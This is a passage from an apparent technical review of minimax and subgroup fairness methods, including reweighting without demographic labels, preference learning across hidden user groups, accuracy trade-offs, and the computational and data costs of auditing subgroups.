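SURE's boxes are defined by features and not the label, so for a flexible model with enough data, weighting them should not change the best prediction for anyone. It can help a network learn a small group's pattern sooner, and SURE's lead in the simulations was clearest in the first 500 of 2,000 passes through the data. On Adult, LSAC and COMPAS, SURE had higher worst-group accuracy than both adversarially reweighted learning and Blind Pareto Fairness. However, Chakrabarti left the sensitive attributes among the features without marking them as sensitive, and some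 of the boxes on COMPAS were just "female" or "under 25". The experiment therefore tests the case where a developer has the attributes but doesn't know which ones matter. When the attributes are missing, a box can only be a proxy for the group, and Wang and colleagues note in their survey that searching for such regions cannot guarantee fairness for any specific demographic group.

### Learning the groups as a mixture

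*Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the population is a mixture of a few hidden groups, each with its own relationship between features and outcome. Its main method, ROME, trains several small prediction networks, called experts, and another network that sets each expert's weight for each person. These weights also serve as the person's degrees of membership in the hidden groups. The objective is 95% average loss and 5% the loss of the worst hidden group, so it favours the average much more than the even split in adversarially reweighted learning does.

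ROME does better than adversarially reweighted learning on three regression tasks, averaged over ten runs. The figures are squared errors for the worst group, so lower is better, and the last row takes the better of two versions of ROME:

| Method | Law school | Crime | US census survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially reweighted learning | 0.829 | 0.0300 | 0.0053 |
| Ordinary network that uses the sensitive attributes | 0.818 | 0.0285 | 0.0046 |
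| ROME | 0.813 | 0.0271 | 0.0047 |

But ROME needs the sensitive attributes for training and for every prediction, because the network that assigns the shares takes them as input. The middle row suggests that much of ROME's lead over adversarially reweighted learning comes from having this information. Even with the attributes, the hidden groups are hard to find. A simpler version with linear models cut the worst group's error by 11% on simulated data, but on the real data it sometimes failed to converge or gave every group nearly the same model.

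### Language models and unlabelled users

The same problem arises when developers train language models on people's preferences. Annotators compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which one people prefer, and developers train the language model to produce responses that score highly. A single reward model fitted to everybody's choices minimizes average loss, so it tends to follow the majority. Some recent work corrects this when the groups are known. *PAFO* (2026) trains a reward model on everyone, then continues training a copy on the minority's data. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) adds parity constraints on attributes such as sex.

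*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) infers groups by clustering users according to their preferences, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' rewards. In a test with two groups of users, the model won 57.8% of comparisons by one group's standards and 55.6% by the other's. Models trained with a single reward did relatively poorly for the minority group.

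Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, drop the reward models and train one language model for each hidden type of annotator. The procedure alternates between guessing each annotator's type and retraining the models using those guesses. Suppose two types are equally common, and the first type's model gives an annotator's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, while the second type's model gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The products are 0.336 and 0.06, so the annotator has an 85% probability of belonging to the first type, and their choices count 85% towards training the first model and 15% towards the second.

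The last step combines the models into one that minimises the largest *regret*, which is the gap between the reward a type gets and the reward its own best model would give it. This can favour a different model from the one that maximises the lowest reward. Suppose the best possible rewards are 9 for one type and 4 for the other, and one candidate model gives them 5 and 4 while another gives them 8 and 3.5. The first candidate has the higher lowest reward, but its largest regret is 4, compared with 1 for the second. Regret excludes the part of a group's disadvantage that no model could remove, and that part pulls plain minimax training towards noisy subgroups.

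Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that such data can't always distinguish populations with different preferences when each person makes only one comparison, however many annotators there are. If half of the annotators like long answers and the other half dislike them equally strongly, every two-way comparison splits 50 to 50, just as it would if nobody cared about length. Asking each person to choose among three responses can distinguish these two populations. If preferences are fairly strong, a short, a medium and a long answer might get 44%, 12% and 44% of the votes, against a third each from people who don't care. The proof assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features of the response. Here the signal about the missing attribute is absent from two-way comparisons but present in three-way choices, which cost little more to collect.

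The closest match to an adversary that reweights by error uses groups of reasoning problems instead of groups of people. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on about 14,000 problems, grouped by how often the model had recently solved them. An adversary then raised the weight of groups with a high mean loss. Compared with standard training, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 9% to 13% in relative terms, across models of three sizes. Problems move between groups as the model improves, so nobody has to assign them to groups in advance. A program can also check the answers, so a high loss is much less likely to come from a wrong label than it is in records of loans or arrests.

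## What the protection costs in accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether protecting a large class of subgroups makes a model less accurate overall. Diana and colleagues (2022) write in a review of related work that the approach "generally leads to a degradation in accuracy", but they don't support this with an experiment. Lahoti and colleagues report that adversarially reweighted learning improved the overall score on two of their three data sets, though they measured AUC, not accuracy.

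Part of the disagreement follows from definitions. Average-loss training aims to minimize mean loss on the training data, so another way of training the same models can do better overall only on a different measure, on people outside the training data, or when average-loss training stopped short of its minimum. AUC is a different measure, and it ignores the balance between the two labels, which is much of what the adversary changed.

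A later comparison suggests that adversarially reweighted learning loses a little accuracy. *Safe Fairness Guarantees Without Demographics in Classification* (Barrainkua, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) compares it with logistic regression on census data from many US states. In all ten state-level results that the paper reports in full, adversarially reweighted learning was less accurate overall, by 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. It beat logistic regression by more than a point on two smaller data sets, though it also trains a more flexible model.

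The loss in accuracy depends on the model, the subgroup class, the labels and the baseline. As the lender's examples showed, protecting subgroups defined by the features reduces a flexible model's accuracy only slightly, but it can double the mean error of a restricted model.

Protecting a larger class of subgroups reduces accuracy more, up to the point where the model guesses for everyone because the minimum group size is below the critical size. For a fixed class, the loss also depends on the data. Kearns and colleagues measured how the error rate rises as they tighten a parity limit on subgroups defined by linear rules. From the loosest to the strictest limit, it rose by nearly 10 points on data about crime in US communities and by less than 2 on data about school performance.

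Wrong labels add to the cost, and the baseline matters because almost any method looks free next to a badly tuned model.

### Three kinds of cost

A drop in overall accuracy can mean three different things. In a *transfer*, some people lose and the worst-served group gains. In *waste*, some people lose and nobody gains. In *misplaced protection*, training lowers the loss of a subgroup that nobody had a reason to protect, at the expense of real groups. Examples from earlier sections show the difference:

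| Cost | Example | Group losses before | Group losses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 100 applicants with identical records | P 0.22, Q 0.32 | P 0.25, Q 0.25 |
| Waste | Model C instead of model B | Larger 0.16, smaller 0.20 | Larger 0.25, smaller 0.25 |
| Misplaced protection | The lender protects every subset of 20% | Owners 0.33, renters 0.50 | Owners 0.69, renters 0.69 |

Minimax training can shift a large amount of error from one group to another. Diana and colleagues (2021) predicted violent crime rates with linear regression and grouped communities by their largest racial group. Under average-loss training, the mostly white communities had a squared error of 0.005, the lowest of any group. Minimax training reduced the largest group error to just under 0.02, but it raised the error for the white communities to slightly below that level, several times its starting value. Three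 of the groups ended with almost equal errors. This pattern is typical, because lowering one group's loss in a Pareto efficient model requires raising another's, and training continues until at least two groups tie for the highest loss.

Unnecessary loss of accuracy is avoidable in principle. *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, by Martinez and colleagues, describes a Pareto efficient model as doing "no unnecessary harm" and minimizes worst-group loss only among such models. Parity rules have no such safeguard. On COMPAS, Diana and colleagues (2021) protected race and sex groups at the same time. Their minimax model had group error rates between 0.295 and about 0.325, while a model trained for equal error rates had higher rates in every group, from 0.38 to 0.39.

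Balashankar, Lees and colleagues (2019) illustrate the same point in *What is Fair?* with two invented groups, whose best achievable accuracies are 83% and 77%. The best model with equal accuracy gets 60% in both groups, while a second model gets 71% and 63%, and a third gets 63% and 77%. Minimax fairness cannot choose between the second and third models, because the worst-off group gets 63% under each. They propose choosing an efficient model under which each group falls short of its own best accuracy by a similar proportion. This favours the second model, which falls short by 14% and 18%, over the third, which leaves the first group 24% short and the second at its best.

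All three methods require data on which group each person belongs to. Blind Pareto Fairness does not, but it can leave both owners and renters worse off.

Pareto conditions don't prevent misplaced protection. In the lender's case, a developer who knew which borrowers rented would have kept the average-loss model. The entire increase in mean loss, from 0.36 to 0.69, came from protecting subsets that combine owners who default with renters who repay. Only a smaller class of subsets or outside knowledge of the groups can reduce this increase.

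### Capping the worst loss

Strict minimax training lowers the highest group loss even when other groups' losses rise by much more, which is why it selected model E over model D in the discussion of Rawls. The relaxed objective of Diana and colleagues (2021) instead sets a cap γ and minimises the mean loss among models that keep every group's loss at or below γ. With a cap of 0.20, which is the small group's loss under D, it selects D.

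The algorithm gives each group a weight equal to its share of the population plus an extra amount that starts at zero. In each round, the learner finds the model with the lowest weighted loss. The algorithm then multiplies each group's loss minus the cap by a step size and adds the result to the group's extra weight, which never falls below zero. The step size in round t is 1/√t.

This example uses models A, B and C from the first section, with groups of 90% and 10% and a loss cap of 0.20. In round 1 the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the learner picks A, whose losses are 0.10 and 0.50. The smaller group's loss is 0.30 over the cap, so its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.4. In round 2 the weighted losses are 0.290 for A, 0.224 for B and 0.325 for C, so the learner picks B. B's losses, 0.16 and 0.20, are within the cap, so the weights stop changing. The final model makes each prediction with the model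 from a randomly chosen round, so it uses A less often as the number of rounds grows.

Diana and colleagues prove that this method comes close to the best possible mean loss if the learner finds the lowest weighted loss each time. The learner can do this for linear regression, but for classifiers scored by error rate it has to minimise a smoother loss instead, and in that case they call the method a principled heuristic.

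To choose the cap, a developer can first run strict minimax training, whose largest group loss is the lowest feasible cap. The largest group loss under average-loss training is the highest cap worth considering. The developer then compares the mean loss at several caps in between.

The cap is essential when the concern is false positives, such as predicting that someone will reoffend when they will not. A model that predicts nobody will reoffend has a false positive rate of zero in every group, so it satisfies strict minimax fairness but is useless. On the COMPAS training data, the model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 0.37 in its worst group. A cap of 0.05 gave an overall error of 0.39, and a cap of zero gave 0.44.

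A developer without membership records could cap the mean loss of the worst-off subset of a minimum size, which would also keep every group at least that large under the cap. But the cap would have to be very loose to avoid misplaced protection. Under the lender's average-loss model, the worst 20% of applicants have a mean log loss of 1.33, while renters, the worse-served real group, have 0.50. A cap between those values would force the lender to change the model even though both real groups are already under the cap.

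### A comparison across US states

Barrainkua and colleagues argue that methods like the chi-square method and Blind Pareto Fairness are too pessimistic. These methods construct the worst case by reweighting people in the training data, and they use steep losses such as log loss, so outliers can dominate training. SPECTRE, the method Barrainkua and colleagues propose, also trains against the worst distribution in a set, but it builds the set differently.

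SPECTRE first converts each person's features into several hundred wave-like ones, each a cosine or sine of a randomly weighted sum of the originals. The set contains every distribution of features and labels under which the average of each new feature stays close to its average in the data. The margin allowed is

margin = λ₀ × √(variance of the feature ÷ number of people)

The margin is about 0.002 when λ₀ is 0.3, the variance is 0.5 and there are 10,000 people. A distribution in this set may include combinations of features that nobody in the data has, which reweighting cannot produce. SPECTRE can also train directly on the error rate. The earlier result that minimax training cannot lower plain error rates does not apply, because it concerned weights on individual people and models that give definite answers.

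The developer tunes λ₀ and how fast the waves vary. Slow waves give a nearly straight boundary that follows the majority's pattern, and very fast ones fit noise.

This set is much narrower than the classes in earlier sections. Most minorities differ from the population in their average features by far more than 0.002, so their distributions lie outside the set and SPECTRE's worst case does not cover them. Barrainkua and colleagues acknowledge that SPECTRE does not optimise any specific notion of fairness and regard its worst case as a stand-in. In their formula for the worst-case loss, the margin appears as a penalty on large coefficients, a standard defence against overfitting, so some of the gain for small groups may come from a smoother model.

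The main test used the 2018 American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau survey. It covered two predictions, whether a person has a job and whether a worker earns more than $50,000, each in 20 randomly chosen states, for 40 tasks in total. Each method was scored on its worst racial group and, separately, on its worst group defined by race and sex together, with results averaged over ten random splits of the data. The strongest competitor on overall accuracy was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

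SPECTRE had the highest average worst-group accuracy and the smallest variation between states. Barrainkua and colleagues put its gains over XGBoost at up to 20 to 40 percentage points for the most vulnerable groups, for an overall drop of 1 to 4 points. Here are the states for which they print results by race, with SPECTRE tuned on overall accuracy:

| State and task | People in smallest racial group | Overall accuracy, XGBoost | Overall accuracy, SPECTRE | Worst racial group, XGBoost | Worst racial group, SPECTRE |
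|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana, income | 3 | 77.8% | 72.9% | 15.2% | 62.5% |
| Vermont, income | 2 | 77.7% | 75.8% | 41.9% | 67.1% |
| Louisiana, employment | 1 | 77.5% | 76.0% | 46.6% | 66.1% |
| Rhode Island, income | 1 | 79.2% | 76.8% | 59.1% | 73.3% |
| Oregon, employment | 21 | 78.9% | 77.5% | 63.2% | 69.9% |
| Connecticut, employment | 8 | 79.3% | 77.5% | 58.0% | 62.7% |
| Michigan, employment | 21 | 79.5% | 77.8% | 65.6% | 64.5% |

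The gain is 14 to 47 points in the four states where the smallest group has one to three people. In the other three states, the change ranges from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 7. The largest gain was therefore measured on only a handful of people. Each test used 30% of the data, so a group of three has about one person in the test set, and its accuracy in most runs is either 0% or 100%. XGBoost's 15.2% in Montana has a standard deviation of 30.4 points, which is what would result if the worst group's accuracy was zero in eight of the ten runs and 76% in the other two.

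The cost in Montana fell on many more people. Overall accuracy dropped by 4.9 points, which is more than the stated range, and accuracy for the worse-served sex dropped from 73.4% to 67.7%. That transfer of accuracy is hard to defend on this evidence. Oregon looks better, with a gain of 6.7 points for the worst-served racial group and an overall drop of 1.4 points.

Barrainkua and colleagues also ranked the methods on each task and tested whether the ranks differed by more than chance. SPECTRE ranked significantly higher on worst-group accuracy than all seven other methods that do not use race or sex, including logistic regression (p = 0.005) and XGBoost (p = 0.012). Rankings ignore the size of each gain, so a few very large gains cannot produce this result, but tiny groups can still determine which method ranks first in a state.

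Among the older methods, adversarially reweighted learning was statistically indistinguishable from logistic regression and XGBoost in the same test, while Blind Pareto Fairness and the chi-square method did significantly worse than both. The chi-square method's overall accuracy was between 47% and 56% in every state-level result, which is close to chance.

### How the results were picked

A comparison like this can favour a method by the way it picks settings. Each method that needed tuning got 20 settings to choose from. For SPECTRE, Barrainkua and colleagues used a validation set without race or sex and tried four rules:

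- the highest accuracy
- the lowest error on the worse-predicted label
- the highest accuracy among settings whose error on that label is within a tolerance
- the lowest error on that label among the five most accurate settings

A developer with no membership records could follow any of these rules, but could not choose the one that worked best in each state, because that requires the test results. The table therefore uses one rule throughout.

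For Blind Pareto Fairness and the relaxed minimax method, Barrainkua and colleagues report the setting with the best worst-group accuracy, which nobody could identify without group labels. They also considered worst-group accuracy when choosing the setting for XGBoost, and three minimax methods had access to race and sex labels throughout training and validation. These advantages for the competitors make SPECTRE's lead more convincing. However, the neural networks behind most of the rival methods trained for 1,000 passes at a single learning rate, which may have led them to overfit in the smaller states.

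### COMPAS and German Credit

The advantage is less clear on two smaller data sets. German Credit has 1,000 loan applicants, grouped by sex and marital status together. The last column also splits these groups at age 25. The figures are percentages, with the standard deviation across runs after the ± sign.

| Method | COMPAS, overall | COMPAS, worst racial group | German Credit, overall | German Credit, worst status group | German Credit, worst status-and-age group |
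|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 66.9 | 59.5 ± 9.3 | 72.7 | 54.7 ± 4.5 | 12.5 ± 15.8 |
| XGBoost | 67.1 | 56.6 ± 12.6 | 73.5 | 55.1 ± 8.4 | 20.0 ± 24.5 |
| Chi-square method | 51.7 | 36.6 ± 17.3 | 54.9 | 46.5 ± 6.7 | 29.6 ± 19.0 |
| Adversarially reweighted learning | 68.1 | 55.3 ± 19.6 | 74.0 | 60.9 ± 8.3 | 20.0 ± 24.5 |
| Blind Pareto Fairness | 58.6 | 55.1 ± 2.2 | 47.1 | 41.4 ± 2.4 | 34.5 ± 9.0 |
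| SPECTRE, tuned on accuracy | 67.9 | 56.0 ± 15.9 | 71.1 | 62.9 ± 10.3 | 44.1 ± 20.5 |
| Minimax training with known groups | 66.9 | 59.5 ± 9.3 | 71.3 | 49.8 ± 8.9 | 17.8 ± 24.5 |

No method beat plain logistic regression on the worst racial group in COMPAS. Minimax training with known groups matched it to the first decimal, so the two may have learned nearly the same classifier. The best of SPECTRE's four versions reached 59.0%. Most of the gaps are three or four points, which is small compared with standard deviations of 9 to 20.

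To find out why, Barrainkua and colleagues trained SPECTRE's underlying classifier on one racial group at a time and tested it on the same group. For most groups it still did poorly. Minimax training can give a group more weight, but it cannot help much if the model predicts that group badly even when trained on it alone.

On German Credit, SPECTRE had the best result for the worst status group, two points ahead of adversarially reweighted learning, which was three points more accurate overall. Both results are modest, because 700 of the 1,000 applicants are labeled "good risk" and approving everybody would be right 70% of the time. With age added, SPECTRE leads logistic regression, XGBoost and adversarially reweighted learning by over 20 points. However, a mean of 20.0 with a deviation of 24.5 matches a worst-group accuracy of 0% in six runs and 50% in four, which again suggests groups with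 only a few test members.

### Tree ensembles as the baseline

Papers on minimax training usually compare their method with an ordinary neural network, but tree ensembles such as XGBoost tend to be more accurate on tabular data. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) tested whether including tree ensembles changes the conclusions. They trained more than 340,000 configurations of 17 types of model on eight data sets, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, each divided into four groups by two binary attributes such as race and sex.

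The tree ensembles, trained on ordinary average loss, matched or beat the robust and fairness methods on overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the gap between groups on every data set. In two cases another method had a higher best worst-group accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant. On three of the four largest data sets, XGBoost was significantly better than both chi-square training and robust training with known groups on overall and worst-group accuracy.

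Worst-group accuracy also depended on how the developer chose among trained models. Across the configurations of a typical model type, overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy had a correlation of 0.87, so picking the most accurate model, which requires no group labels, usually gives a good result for the worst group too. Picking the model with the lowest worst-subset loss was much less reliable. It significantly reduced worst-group accuracy for networks trained with the robust methods but made little difference for XGBoost, probably because a network can achieve a low worst-subset loss by predicting close to one half for everybody.

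Gardner and colleagues caution that the robust methods need a smooth model and so ran only on neural networks. The experiments therefore cannot show whether the trees did better because of the type of model or the training objective, and they do not rule out that robust training could match the trees.

The results are further limited for a developer without membership records because the setup includes the sensitive attributes as features, so the trees could split on them directly. Reducing race to two categories also hides the smallest groups. In the state comparison, which kept up to nine racial groups, XGBoost was no better than logistic regression on the worst group. Trees are a strong baseline for large groups, but the evidence for very small groups is weak for any method.

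### Separate models for learned groups

Another way to avoid the cost is to stop asking a single model to serve everyone. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, train a small neural network that assigns each person to one of two to four groups on the basis of their features, and a separate logistic regression for each group. Nobody supplies the sensitive attribute. Their definition of fairness without harm has two conditions:

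- *Rationality*: each group's own model has an error rate no higher than that of a single model trained on everyone.
- *Envy-freeness*: each group's own model has an error rate no higher, on that group, than any other group's model.

Training increases the sum of these differences in error. A penalty keeps the groups balanced, because without it the network put most people in one group.

With two groups, the method was more accurate overall than a single logistic regression on all five data sets. The gain ranged from 0.6 points on violent reoffending to 3.5 on German Credit. The method was also more accurate than separate models for groups defined by a recorded attribute such as race or sex. On Adult, accuracy was 83.4% with learned groups, 81.3% with one model and 80.7% with separate models by race. Learned groups can combine attributes; on COMPAS, one of the two groups had an especially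 high share of non-white men under 45.

This method raises accuracy where minimax training tends to lower it, but its two conditions apply only to the groups that the network found. Women or Black applicants, scattered across those groups, could still be worse off than under the single model. The conditions are also easy to meet, since identical copies of the single model satisfy both exactly.

The accuracy figures are probably optimistic as well. Cai and colleagues split each data set into training and test portions but mention no validation set, and they chose the settings that scored highest on their own fairness measure for each data set. For several other measures, including the number of violated conditions, they report the results from the point where test accuracy was highest. The baseline may also have been weak. Its error rate on Adult was 18.7%, while Hu and colleagues, in the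 tests described earlier, got 15.3% from a linear model trained to minimize average loss. That is also lower than the 16.6% that Cai and colleagues got with learned groups, though the two papers may have prepared the data differently.

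## What it costs in computation and data

Minimax training takes more computing time and data than average-loss training because the worst-served subgroup can change whenever the model changes. Most methods treat training as a repeated game in which one player trains models and the other decides which groups need more weight.

### The game with known groups

Diana and colleagues (2021) call the players the learner and the regulator. The regulator starts by giving each group a weight equal to its share of the population. In each round, the learner finds the model with the lowest weighted loss, and the regulator then raises the weights:

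new weight of group k = old weight × exp(step size × loss of group k)

This update rule is known as *exponential weights*. The final model makes each prediction with the model from a randomly chosen round. Here are the first rounds for models A, B and C from the first section, with a step size of 1/√t in round t:

| Round | Weight, larger group | Weight, smaller group | Smaller group's share of the weight | Model chosen |
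|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 10.0% | A |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.165 | 14.2% | A |
| 3 | 1.068 | 0.235 | 18.0% | B |
| 4 | 1.171 | 0.264 | 18.4% | B |

Once the smaller group has more than a sixth of the weight, the learner picks B in every round. After 100 rounds the final model uses A 2% of the time, so the smaller group's expected loss is 0.206, slightly above the minimax value of 0.20.

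If there are K groups and losses lie between 0 and 1, then after

T = ln K ÷ (2ε²)

rounds the largest group loss is within ε of the lowest achievable value. Getting within 0.05 takes about 140 rounds for two groups and about 2,400 for 161,800 groups.

The proof rescales the weights to add up to one. In every round the learner's weighted loss is at most the minimax value, because the minimax model was available and its loss on each group is no higher than that. Exponential weights guarantees that the weighted loss, averaged over the rounds, is at most √(ln K ÷ 2T) below the worst group's average loss, which is what the regulator would have got by putting all the weight on that group from the start. The worst group's average loss is therefore at most the minimax value plus √(ln K ÷ 2T).

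The version that caps group losses has a much weaker guarantee. Its bound on the number of rounds grows with the square of K and is about 16 million for two groups at the same precision. These are worst-case figures, and real runs can be far shorter.

Minimax training has a computational advantage over parity training because its weights are never negative. Parity training may have to raise some group's loss to equalise losses, and that requires a negative weight. Squared error with negative weights is no longer convex, so the learner can't reliably solve even linear regression.

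Retraining the model in every round takes a lot of computation, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to find the best neural network. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues, 2022) gives two methods that update the model in small steps instead. The simpler one finds the group with the highest loss, draws one person from it and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the loss on that person. For convex losses, the model's distance from the minimax value after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The second method keeps exponential weights on the groups and uses all the data at every step, which improves the rate to 1/T. If the problem-specific constant in both bounds is 1 and there are eight groups, getting within 0.01 of the minimax value takes 10,000 steps of the simpler method and about 290 of the second.

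Both methods average the model's parameters over the rounds to produce a single model. Abernethy and colleagues argue that the randomised model of Diana and colleagues could be a problem for decisions that strongly affect people. To keep training from focusing only on one group that is very hard to predict, they blend each group with a share p of the whole population before comparing losses. At p = ½, this gives the objective of adversarially reweighted learning, apart from a factor of two.

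### Too many groups to list

The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of groups, but the regulator has to update every group's weight in every round. Suppose a developer has 50 yes/no features and wants to protect every subgroup defined by the values of exactly ten of them. There are about 10 billion ways to choose the ten features and 1,024 ways to set them to yes or no, which gives about 10¹³ subgroups. A computer that updated a million weights per second would need four months for one round.

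Alternatively, the regulator can act as an auditor and name only the subgroup that fares worst. Kearns and colleagues designed such a game to enforce their limit on differences in false positive rates. In each round, the learner trains against all the subgroups found so far. The regulator then searches for the subgroup with the largest violation under an even mixture of all the models so far. This version is simple, but it is proven to converge only in the limit, with no useful bound on the number of rounds. A second version adds random noise to the learner's accumulated costs and provably converges in a polynomial number of rounds.

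### Why auditing is as hard as learning

Auditing a model for subgroups with high error rates is itself a learning problem, because it amounts to predicting which people the model gets wrong. Suppose a model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 people, and 40 of the mistakes fall in a subgroup of 200. The subgroup's error rate is 20%, twice the average. A rule that guesses the model is wrong about everyone in the subgroup and right about everyone else would be correct for 40% of the mistakes and 82% of the correct predictions. The average of the two is 61%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Conversely, if a rule averages above 50%, the people it flags have an above-average error rate.

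In general, if the subgroup is a share s of the population, its error rate exceeds the overall rate e by d, and mistakes and correct predictions count equally, then

accuracy of the guess = ½ + s × d ÷ (2e(1 − e))

This follows from an identity that Němeček and colleagues prove for approval rates. It also means that a search for the most accurate guess favours large subgroups. The search maximises s × d, so a small subgroup with a very high error rate may score lower than a large one with a moderate excess.

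Learning theorists call the underlying task *weak agnostic learning*. The algorithm receives labelled examples and a class of rules, none of which has to fit the labels well. If some rule in the class is right with probability at least ½ + ε, the algorithm must efficiently find a rule that is right with probability at least ½ + ε′, where ε′ is positive but may be smaller than ε.

Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing for approval rates or false positive rates is equivalent to this task, so an efficient method for one yields an efficient method for the other. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for multicalibration. The same reasoning applies to error rates. Given any labelled data, one could treat the positive labels as a model's mistakes and use an auditor to find the subgroup with the most excess error. The rule defining that subgroup would predict the labels.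 A fast auditor that worked on all data would therefore solve learning problems that researchers believe have no fast solution.

Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, Kearns and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm can audit every population when conjunctions or linear rules define the subgroups. The general algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues takes time proportional to the number of subgroups, N. They also show, under cryptographic assumptions, that any algorithm for multicalibration needs time of at least order Nᵗ for some constant t above zero. The result doesn't specify t. If t were ½, the bound for the 10¹³ subgroups would be about three million steps, which a computer can run easily.

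These are worst-case results, and they depend on the class of subgroups. If the class contains every subset above a minimum size, for example, the worst one is easy to find by sorting the losses.

### Ordinary learning routines as oracles

In practice, an ordinary learning routine can do the search. The theory treats this routine as an *oracle*, meaning that it always returns the best rule in its class. Kearns and colleagues need one oracle for the learner and one for the auditor. Each oracle takes a penalty for predicting 0 and a penalty for predicting 1 for every person, and finds the rule with the lowest total penalty. The equivalence they prove between auditing and learning holds separately for each data set, so a routine that learns well on some data can also audit well on the same data, however it performs in the worst case.

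In practice the routine is a heuristic. In their 2018 experiments, Kearns and colleagues fitted one linear regression to the cost of predicting 0 and another to the cost of predicting 1, and chose the prediction with the lower estimate. The game is then no longer guaranteed to converge, because the proof assumes that both players respond optimally. Anyone can check a subgroup that the heuristic finds against the data, but a badly served subgroup may exist even when the heuristic finds none. Adversarially reweighted learning may also miss the worst subgroup, because its adversary improves by small steps.

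In the 2018 experiments, the game stabilised after a few thousand rounds on data from 2,053 law students. On 2,021 records from Adult, with only three protected features, the error rate was still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds. In a few cases, a simpler algorithm that equalised false positive rates on one attribute at a time beat the subgroup algorithm on both error and subgroup fairness, which would be impossible with true oracles.

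The trade-off could still be attractive. On data from 1,994 US communities, the game cut the largest violation from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup of 10% of the population, this would shrink a 26-point gap in false positive rates to less than 5 points.

To check the auditor, Kearns and colleagues reduced the protected features on the communities data to two and measured the violation for all 400 subgroups on a grid of linear rules. The largest violation fell from 0.028 in round 1 to below 0.0028 by round 1,301, so the heuristic auditor had not missed any large violation. However, brute force is possible with two features anyway, and this result is little evidence about the full set of 18. All of these results are for the training data.

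### Exact search

Mixed-integer optimisation solvers, which handle problems where some variables must be whole numbers, can search a subgroup class exactly. They rule out large parts of the class without checking each subgroup, and if they finish, they have proved that no subgroup is worse than the one they found. The time still grows exponentially in the worst case, but Němeček and colleagues note that the best solvers have become about 22% more efficient each year, not counting hardware improvements.

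A 2026 study compared an exact solver with the heuristic of Kearns and colleagues on census data from California. On samples of 50,000 people, the solver found the most unfair conjunction and proved that none was worse. For linear rules, it hit its 10,000-second limit before completing a proof, but it still found notably larger violations than the heuristic did. A developer who relied on the heuristic could therefore have declared an unfair classifier fair.

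Němeček and colleagues also trained linear classifiers this way. Each time the solver finds a candidate classifier, a second search looks for a subgroup on which the classifier violates the limit. If there is one, the solver adds a constraint for that subgroup and continues. One data set had 56 million possible subgroups, but no run on any of the five data sets needed more than 47 constraints. When the subgroups were conjunctions, violations on new people were mostly less than 1.5 times the limit, and accuracy fell only modestly.

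These runs used 10,000 training records, four hours of computing and up to five minutes for each subgroup search. The limit applied to false positive rates, and the subgroups were combinations of recorded protected attributes. A similar approach could work for minimax training with linear models, but these solvers scale poorly to models with many parameters, such as neural networks.

### How much data the subgroups need

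Data requirements grow much more slowly than search time. Suppose a developer has one fixed model and measures its error rate on n members of a subgroup. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured rate is off by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). With M subgroups, the chance that any of the M measurements is off by that much is at most M times as large, which is known as the union bound. Setting the total to 5% gives

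n = ln(40M) ÷ (2ε²)

With the same 50 features, there are 100 rules with one condition, 4,900 with two and 156,800 with three, or 161,800 in all. Here is what it takes to measure every error rate to within 5 points:

| Subgroups | Number | Members needed in each | Time to check all, at a million per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subgroup | 1 | 740 | Negligible |
| Up to three conditions | 161,800 | 3,140 | 0.2 seconds |
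| Exactly ten conditions | 10¹³ | 6,730 | 4 months |

Going from 161,800 subgroups to 10¹³ roughly doubles the data needed per subgroup and makes the search about 65 million times larger. The total data needed grows much faster than the data per subgroup, because subgroups defined by many conditions are small. If each feature independently splits the population in half, a subgroup defined by three conditions contains one person in eight, so the developer needs data on about 25,000 people. A subgroup defined by ten conditions contains one person in 1,024, which raises the requirement to about 6.9 million people.

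Training needs more data than measuring a fixed model, because the learner chooses the model after seeing the data. With a million candidate models and the 161,800 subgroups, M is the product of the two numbers, and each subgroup needs about 5,900 members.

### Subgroups with too little data

One response is to protect only the subgroups that are large enough to measure. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, consider q yes/no sensitive attributes, which define 2^q subgroups. With ten attributes and 5,000 people, the average subgroup has about five members. Their method drops the small subgroups but adds the groups defined by a single attribute, such as all women, so that people in dropped subgroups still get some protection. They prove that the error in measuring unfairness is of order √(log M ÷ n), where M is the number of protected groups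 and n is the size of the smallest one (or of its complement, if that is smaller). Adding groups therefore increases the error only slightly, as long as none of them is tiny.

The method also avoids a separate search for each group to tell its predictions from everyone else's. A single adversary covers all the groups by fitting both a combination of group memberships and a function of the model's predictions so that the two match as closely as possible. The method aims for parity, meaning the same distribution of predictions in every group, rather than minimax fairness, and it needs the sensitive attributes during training.

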